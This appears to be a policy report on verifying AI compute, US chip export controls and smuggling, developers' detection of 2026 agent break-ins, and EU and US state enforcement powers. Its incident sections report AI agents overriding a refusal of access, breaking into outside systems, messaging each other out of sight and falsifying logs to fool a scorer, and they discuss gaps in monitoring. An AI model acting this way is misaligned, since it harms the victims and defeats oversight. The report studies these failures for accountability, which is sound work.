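Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. The vast majority of the other methods they review need years of research. Their main suggestion for the meantime is to rely on access instead of technology, since an inspector who is allowed to enter the building and read the code can do without many of the sensors and proofs.

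Harack and colleagues consider a harder case, where armies and intelligence agencies run secret work on the same machines and still have to show that it follows the rules. The report proposes a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, instead of letting foreign inspectors read the code. Each chip or network device would produce a short fingerprint of the data it handled. The owner would later bring the data to the neutral site, where a computer would confirm that the data matches the fingerprint, test it against the rules, and release only the result.

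Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months of focused effort, while new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. Scher and Thiergart estimate that designing and testing one external device would take less than two years, after which owners could fit it to chips they already have. The two estimates for external devices are further apart than they look, because only the shorter one includes installation. Neither covers the whole system, and Harack and colleagues say the cost, difficulty and time of deploying the network version at scale are still open questions.

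One check Scher and Thiergart suggest requires access to the building but not to the code. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users, because an answer is a few kilobytes of text. It could not efficiently join a large training run, because chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights, which for a very large model can be a terabyte or more at a time. The check would be fairly cheap and would reveal nothing about what users asked.

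A government that already tolerates foreign inspectors could therefore begin soon, using cameras and counting chips, but one that fears what inspectors would learn has to wait for instruments that don't yet exist. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem in arms control.

### How much error a threshold can tolerate

Compute accounting will never be exact, so the question is how large an error matters. Suppose one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes

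$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\times 86{,}400} \approx 2.9 \text{ million chip-days},$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. If inspectors cannot account for a share $e$ of $N$ chips, a violator who uses all of that share needs

$$t = \frac{2.9\times10^{6}}{e\,N} \text{ days}$$

to complete the run without being noticed.

| Chips covered | Time for a secret run with 5% unaccounted for | Largest error that rules out a secret run within a year |
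|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 580 days | 7.9% |
| 1 million | About 58 days | 0.8% |
| 10 million | About 6 days | 0.08% |

With 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent error is tolerable, because a violator would need more than a year and a half to finish a secret training run, and by then the model might be out of date. With a million chips, the same error would allow six secret runs a year. Inspectors would have to reduce the error to below 1 per cent, which is difficult if they are inferring a chip's work from its power use. Accountants at large plutonium plants have the same problem. Under a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, which the EU's AI Act uses, every time in the table would be a tenth as long.

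The calculation pessimistically assumes that a violator knows the size of the error and can use all of it every day without anyone revealing the violation. But it also assumes that training an equally capable model will always take 10^26 operations, which is optimistic because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, after three years a violator could train an equivalent model with an eighth of the operations. With a million chips and a 5 per cent error, that would take about a week.

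Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but the rule would then cover more companies and smaller computing jobs. Baker and colleagues don't think anyone can hold back a given level of ability indefinitely this way. They see verification as a way to watch the newest models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. If preparing those defences took too long, states could also limit chip manufacturing, at considerable cost.

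Distributed training weakens the measure in another way. An agreement might exempt small data centres, say those with up to 5,000 chips, to save inspectors' time and protect owners' privacy. Twenty exempt sites could have 100,000 chips in total, and if they could train one model together without losing much efficiency, they would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state breaking an agreement might well do this, and Harack and colleagues assume that it will be practical. Both conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, which would mean more visits and more owners whose privacy needs protecting.

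### American export controls

The United States already tries to control where AI chips go, and has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department has broad authority to allow or block such exports without asking Congress, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also proposed the reporting rule for large training runs, has to find out whether exporters obey.

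The Bureau of Industry and Security has few people to check how exported goods are used. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The goods had already shipped in all but 54 of these cases. Export control officers at American embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of the checks. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* counts 25 such officers, which would be about 65 checks each. The total covers every kind of controlled product, so probably far fewer checks were on AI chips.

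Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports that the administration wants to raise the Bureau's budget from $235 million to $450 million. The administration also wants the Bureau to have more than 65 officers abroad, but Congress decides how much of the plan to fund.

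Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but this is weak evidence about chips. One settlement, with Cadence Design Systems over chip-design software, accounted for $95 million. Penalties also depend on what investigators find and how severely they punish it, and don't measure the violations investigators miss.

Even a completed check may not show where the chips are. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Supermicro, alleging that they sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia and diverted more than $510 million worth to China. According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, the men allegedly prepared for inspections by setting out dummy servers in labelled Supermicro boxes while the real ones were already on their way to China. One of the three, a co-founder of the company,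 has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, picking 300 boxes at random would not have helped an inspector who only read the labels. The inspector would have had to switch on the servers and verify the chips' identities electronically.

### How many chips get through

Public figures on chip smuggling come from detected cases. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that a 2025 Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Prosecutors' figures cover single schemes. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the October 2026 arrest of Greg Lui, a Californian company owner, for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million.

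These sums are easier to interpret as numbers of chips. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* mentions an order in the Lui case for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million in total. If each server held the usual eight chips, the price was about $35,000 per chip.

| Case | Value | Approximate chips at $35,000 | Days for them to do 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
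| Lui | $300 million | 8,500 | 340 |
| Supermicro | $510 million | 14,500 | 200 |
| Financial Times investigation | $1 billion | 28,400 | 100 |

The chip numbers are rough because some servers held newer and more expensive chips. The last column assumes that one buyer got all the chips and connected them, which may not have happened. The cases may also overlap, so adding them up could count some chips twice. The larger figures are still big enough to matter for a frontier model, and they cover only what journalists and prosecutors discovered.

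In October 2026 Nvidia called the chip diversion that authorities and the media had found "insignificant" compared with the computing capacity China already has. After an earlier case, in which prosecutors accused four people of smuggling hundreds of chips through a front company called Janford Realtor, an Nvidia spokesman argued that smuggled chips are impractical for data centres because the company will not support or repair them (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). Erich Grunewald, who studies compute governance, told Transformer that some shipments contain 10,000 chips and go straight into data centres. Nvidia knows its sales better than anyone, but it also profits from them. Neither side's evidence establishes how many chips have been smuggled in total.

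Prosecution is also slow. Lui's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, and he was free until October 2026. Nitze's standard for arms control requires detection early enough to deny the violator the benefit. A conviction would come too late to meet that standard, because the buyers would have had the chips for about two years.

### Chips that report where they are

Location verification would shorten that delay. In the version Transformer describes, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Guangzhou is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Guangzhou would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur.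 Its owner could slow the reply down but not speed it up. Scher and Thiergart note that the weak point is the secret key inside the chip. Anyone who extracts the key can have another machine answer from the expected location.

Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make a check of this kind compulsory, and a House committee passed it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The bill would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies, or signals from the chips. It would also require chipmakers to report suspected diversion to the government. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. That made it likely to become law, but Congress still had to pass the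 defence bill.

Nvidia acted first, saying on 30 November that it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for confirming which chips a customer has and where they are. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, so most of its chips are probably still outside the system.

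### Objections to tracking

The industry first objected that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed the story. Nvidia's own announcement is better evidence, because it shows that tracking works when customers install the software as asked. It does not yet show that tracking works against a smuggler with good engineers.

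Buyers may worry that a device that reports to a foreign government also contains hidden functions. Baker and colleagues take this risk seriously for verification hardware in general and recommend simple, open designs that both sides can inspect. A location check by itself cannot switch a chip off, but Foster plans a stricter bill next year under which an advanced chip would need to verify a licence before connecting. Whoever issued the licences would then have power over the owner's data centre. Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which the owner issues its own licences, and the verifier would learn about each one but could not refuse it.

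In reply to privacy concerns, Scher and Thiergart say that a chip can prove its general location without revealing its exact address. Export rules usually require knowing only the country. Auditing a customer's whole stock of chips reveals more, including how much computing power the customer has, which competitors would like to know.

The objection with the most money behind it is that tracking could hurt sales, because it adds costs and some customers may not want it. The best reply is that tracking could allow more exports, because a government that can verify where chips are and how customers use them has less need to ban sales to whole countries. Washington has not yet offered to allow more exports in return for tracking. In mid-November, while Congress was considering tracking, the Commerce Department announced limits on shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore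 and Thailand. Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have a material impact on its business.

Tracking also cannot deal with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries, because the chips stay where the exporter said they would be and the customer uses them over the internet. On 16 November the Bureau issued an interim rule on such remote access, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. To enforce it, the Bureau has to find out who is renting the chips and sometimes what they are training. It would need the part of Baker and colleagues' scheme that accounts for how customers use chips, which is much further from ready than the part that locates them.

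## What AI developers know about their own systems

An AI developer can read its own code and logs without asking permission, so it should learn sooner than any regulator when a model does something forbidden. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. Each company had believed something false about its own tests, and finding out took between nine days and about three months.

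| Incident | What the developer assumed | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the affected party heard from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Its agents could not freely reach the internet or each other | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | Its agent would accept a refusal of access | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | 11 August | 10 September |
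| Anthropic and three organisations | The tests had no internet access | From April | Anthropic, in a later review | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach |

### How the break-ins came to light

Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had told law enforcement and knew that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but did not know whose model was behind them. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about activity inside the company's own network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. They learned that it had already done so, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the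 OpenAI accidental attack*. Until that investigation, OpenAI had logs of the agents' activity but had not connected them to the break-in.

The Australian case took longer. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines met a refusal when it asked for some of the data, and got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, anyway. It reached aggregate figures and internal files, though apparently no personal data. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and emailed the government on 10 September. The 84 days that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about were made up of

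$$\underbrace{54}_{\text{event to detection}} + \underbrace{30}_{\text{detection to notice}} = 84 .$$

OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox for reporting security flaws, which staff check once a day. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, then took until 15 September to alert the national signals intelligence agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too.

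In November the Australian government said it would make prompt reporting compulsory, though Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) notes that the government gave no deadlines or penalties. Such a duty could shorten the 30 days but not the 54, because a company can't report a break-in it hasn't found.

Two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic began checking 141,006 past evaluation runs. By the next day it had identified six in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest incidents date from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), so they had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days. Anthropic then took three days to notify the organisations, a tenth of the time OpenAI took in Australia.

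### Untested settings and unread logs

Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The simulation, supplied by a contractor called Irregular, did have internet access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking internet access before the tests began would have helped. This check was easier to miss because one company described the environment and the other provided it. Anthropic now says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and promises stricter checks on contractors.

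Such a check would probably not have saved OpenAI, whose agents got out by a route that nobody at the company knew about.

Both companies did keep records that could have revealed the break-ins. In all four runs that affected one of Anthropic's three organisations, the model's written reasoning eventually noted that the system was real. Nobody acted on it at the time. Reading a few transcripts at random would have been little help. With six bad runs among 141,006, the chance that a random 1 per cent sample contains at least one is

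$$1 - 0.99^{6} \approx 6\% .$$

Staff would have to read about 39 per cent of the runs, or some 55,000 transcripts, to raise that chance to 95 per cent. This is realistic only with screening software, which could just as well screen every run.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI is using its models to help review about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has so far told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended, so the two in the table are a small sample.

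The logs may not be entirely reliable either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, they found that agents had falsified parts of the record, always on a small scale and apparently to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different copies of the record. The three researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they had no chance to address the difference.

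### Partial monitoring and dismissed alarms

A developer can monitor a model by having software read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident says the company had focused this monitoring on internal coding rather than research work such as training and testing. OpenAI had also switched off many of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full capabilities. Anthropic had done much the same. Both companies say their normal safeguards would have flagged or blocked the behaviour. That is plausible, but it also means they applied the most safeguards to the least dangerous versions of their models.

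A figure for monitoring coverage can mislead if break-ins are concentrated in the workloads that aren't monitored. Suppose monitoring covers 90 per cent of a company's workloads and catches 95 per cent of the break-ins that start there. If break-ins are spread evenly across workloads, monitoring catches about 86 per cent of all break-ins. If nine in ten start in the unmonitored workloads, it catches fewer than 10 per cent.

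A lack of alarms was only part of OpenAI's problem. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the same cybersecurity evaluation that later led to the attack. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

On 5 July, after an internal service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline, repaired it, and let the evaluations resume on 7 July. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI had assumed that the repairs would work, much as Anthropic had assumed that its tests were isolated.

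Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered. The "20 July" in the table is when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. By then, some of its staff had known for about eight weeks that agents were getting around their restrictions, but this knowledge had not reached the people who could have stopped the tests for good.

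### The developers' defence

Anthropic presents its disclosure as a sign that its checks work. It found the incidents in a review it started itself, and the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. OpenAI made a similar case to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised for the Medicare delay but said the company now monitors tests in real time. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he says this let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. The report doesn't specify whether the 48 hours began with the break-in or with its discovery, which were 54 days apart in the Medicare case. Either way, OpenAI was giving notice faster, but its agents were still getting into government systems.

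The order of discovery weakens the defence. Hugging Face detected the July attack first and announced it three days before the alert that set off OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's review. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that a review following the Hugging Face revelations also found the Medicare breach. All three discoveries thus depended partly on one victim's good security. However, OpenAI's own tool raised the 19 July alert, and staff would probably have found the Hugging Face credentials even if Hugging Face had kept quiet, though still several days after Hugging Face detected the attack.

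The developers' voluntary disclosures are a stronger argument in their favour. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, and Anthropic could have said nothing to organisations that were unaware of the break-ins. These disclosures are better evidence that the companies are honest than that they can detect break-ins. They show that the companies can find break-ins when they search old logs with a known problem in mind, but not that their routine monitoring would have found them.

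Most of the victims in the table either noticed nothing or heard of the break-in only from the developer. Albanese said that the Australian investigation would examine why government systems had also missed the break-in there (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). When victims don't notice a break-in, the developer's logs are often the only evidence, and nobody else can tell whether its list of incidents is complete. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases like OpenAI's, but Australia can't check this without Anthropic's logs.

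### What the developers changed and who has checked

OpenAI says it has extended the monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluations of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The system is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company claims the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. After what happened on 27 June, the rule about pausing looks more important than the extra alarms, because it requires whoever wants to continue to show that the alarm is false.

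OpenAI also reports tighter network restrictions and is drawing up a single procedure for deciding who may stop an experiment. Kwon promised that the company would notify affected parties at once, even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and says it will expand its continuous monitoring of transcripts.

Outsiders have confirmed much about what the agents did but very little about the repairs. Wijk and colleagues established that roughly 1,200 agents, supposed to be working in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. But the terms of their review excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and the claims in its report. OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was there to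 assist OpenAI's lawyers, so it is less independent than Wijk and colleagues.

According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether a developer's countermeasures address the causes of an incident, and acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had far less time. METR's later assessment inside OpenAI also covers monitoring, so it may produce firmer evidence.

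Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review by METR with access to all the transcripts, and a month later it was still planning one. A second search of the same logs could do more than confirm the first, because it would give some idea of how much both had missed. If Anthropic found $n_1$ bad runs, METR independently found $n_2$, and $m$ of them were the same, a standard estimate of the true number is

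$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} .$$

Anthropic found six incidents. If METR also found six, and four of them matched Anthropic's, the estimated total would be $(6 \times 6)/4 = 9$. The two searches together would have found eight, which suggests that about one more remained. The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. It will also be too low if both teams tend to miss the same kinds of incident, as they might if they used the same AI model to read the logs.

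## What governments may demand and what they can check

METR can search Anthropic's logs only if Anthropic agrees, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand records from AI companies by law and fine those that withhold them. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every company that offers such a model in the EU (a "provider") must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

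The AI Office, a department of the Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It has wide legal powers and about 40 people working on AI safety. By early December the Commission said the Office had used only the first of its powers, the right to ask questions.

### Four articles of the AI Act

The official texts are in the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*. Article 101 covers fines.

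| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance | It must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint outside experts to do so | The answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To order a risk reduced, it needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
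| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider broke the rules or supplied false or incomplete information |

A provider must answer a request under Article 91 and remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers write it. The Commission may ask for more than the documents the Act tells providers to keep, so it could in principle demand the logs of a particular test. But it would have to know the test took place or make a request broad enough to cover it.

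Article 92 allows access through an API (the interface through which software sends queries to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it doesn't mention the weights. The Commission could argue that the broader phrase includes them, and a company could reply that handing over the weights, its most valuable secret, is disproportionate. The Act obliges the Commission to adopt more detailed rules, which may settle this. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft that covers model access, the choice of outside experts and safeguards for companies facing a fine.

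None of these articles expressly lets officials enter a company's offices or question its staff. METR's staff work inside Anthropic under a voluntary arrangement, which gives outsiders a kind of access that the Commission has no clear right to demand.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". If the AI Office can't evaluate a model well, the Commission can't easily use this power. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model, although a court would presumably want good evidence for that too.

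Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission can also settle a case by accepting commitments from the provider and making them binding. EU competition authorities often end cases this way. If talks fail, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fixed sum is the higher of the two only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

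### The AI Office's staff, money and contractors

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds. If ten companies offered models with systemic risk, the unit would have about four people for each, fewer than the six METR has placed at Anthropic.

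Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A 2026 revision of the Act, the Digital Omnibus, also put the Office in charge of AI products that a company builds on its own model and AI built into the largest online platforms.

The available budget figures are about a year old. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the AI Office's budget at €46.5 million and the initial budget of the UK's AI Security Institute at £100 million, more than twice as much. The two sums may not cover the same period or kinds of work. At least two AI Office staff moved to the British institute that year, which suggests that the AI Office had trouble keeping specialists as well as finding them.

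The Commission buys some of the expertise it lacks. It has invited tenders for technical assistance on AI safety, including one contract for its work on evaluating AI agents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR holds a contract to help the AI Office assess the risk of losing control of a model. METR also evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI from inside the companies. Its staff probably understand these companies' models better than anyone else the Commission could hire, but the Commission would be relying on advice from people whose work at the companies it may need to judge. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

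The Commission is also expanding its own testing capacity. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verification, to support model testing. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. Schwab and colleagues report that the Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027, so for now it relies heavily on contractors and on what companies tell it.

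The Office has also opened a secure channel where people who work with providers can report violations. The channel costs little compared with a testing programme, and it is one of the few ways the Office could learn about a test that no company has mentioned.

### From the first questions to planned proceedings

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that date must be wrong because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

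Mondaq describes two groups of requests. The first concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The companies in the second group were easier to identify because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary, while it is much harder to see from outside whether a company monitors its models properly.

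The Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Under the rules on AI products, a company may ignore a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. Article 91, which governs requests about models, gives the provider no such option and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested".

The Commission's next questions were about the summer's break-ins. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon that it had sent specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday, which Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* identifies as 6 November. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission had asked about the incidents in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, already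 refers to an investigation of both companies, so the inquiry began before November. The Commission probably asked in October and followed up on 6 November, although the only earlier requests Virkkunen mentioned were those from August.

The November questions covered how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

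Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced any decision to test a model, demand changes or impose a fine.

### What the Commission was told

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission did not have complete information. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing.

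This can be reconciled with a July statement by a Commission official, quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that both companies had informed the Commission about their incidents before announcing them. The companies told the Commission early about the break-ins they were about to disclose, but the Commission had no way to find out how many others there were. In nuclear safeguards terms, it could question the correctness of a declaration but not establish its completeness.

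The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Commission could still decide that the 30 days OpenAI took to tell Australia would be an undue delay in Europe, but it would have to argue the point in each case. Schwab and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that nobody can breach a duty that has no deadline. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of more detailed commitments, does contain a timetable, but only for companies that have signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, but Meta has not.

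Virkkunen also described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. Schwab and colleagues disagree. They say the Act requires the provider to test its model but does not require anyone else to take part. On their reading, a company could answer "none" when the Commission asks about outside experts and still comply with the Act itself.

Critics want the Commission to rely less on such answers. Uuk summarises an open letter from Pour Demain, two other policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results, and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

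Evaluation results are easier to verify than training compute. With access to the model and enough computing power, the AI Office or a contractor can repeat a test and see whether the score is similar. The AI Office cannot realistically repeat a large training run. It can demand the company's own records of the compute used, but to check them it would need the data centre's records or the chip-accounting methods discussed earlier, and many of the chips will be outside the EU.

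### Whether the Act covers internal tests

The companies could argue that the break-ins happened before the Act applied to the models. Some legal experts say the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

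Bloomberg's sources describe a different argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would cover more cases, because a company could break the rules through careless testing even if no agent escaped. The official's argument would let the Commission act only after containment had failed. If two companies ran equally careless tests and an agent escaped from only one of them, the Commission could act only against that company.

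The Commission and the companies can both find support in the Act. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission might argue that an agent that attacks a real company is operating in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended. The companies might reply that the phrase refers to planned trials with real users.

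Timing is less of an obstacle, because although the break-ins took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The Commission also has to show that the EU was affected, which may be why it asked how many incidents had happened there. Punto Informatico suggests that the Commission's broad reading of the Act could lead to its first legal clashes with the companies. In the meantime, the Commission can question providers about their internal tests and safeguards, which Article 92 lists as subjects for talks before the Commission requests access to a model.

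### State laws in the United States

The federal government has no comparable power to question or test frontier developers, and Congress has not passed the bills that would create one. Three states have written their own laws.

| Law | What it requires | Who checks | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | January 2026 |
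| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent compliance audit every year | Outside auditors | 2028, for the audits |

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its requirements are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. The Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports, but the law gives it no power to test a model or search a developer's records. The attorney general can demand evidence in a lawsuit, but must first have a reason to suspect a violation. An employee may provide that reason, since the law also protects whistleblowers.

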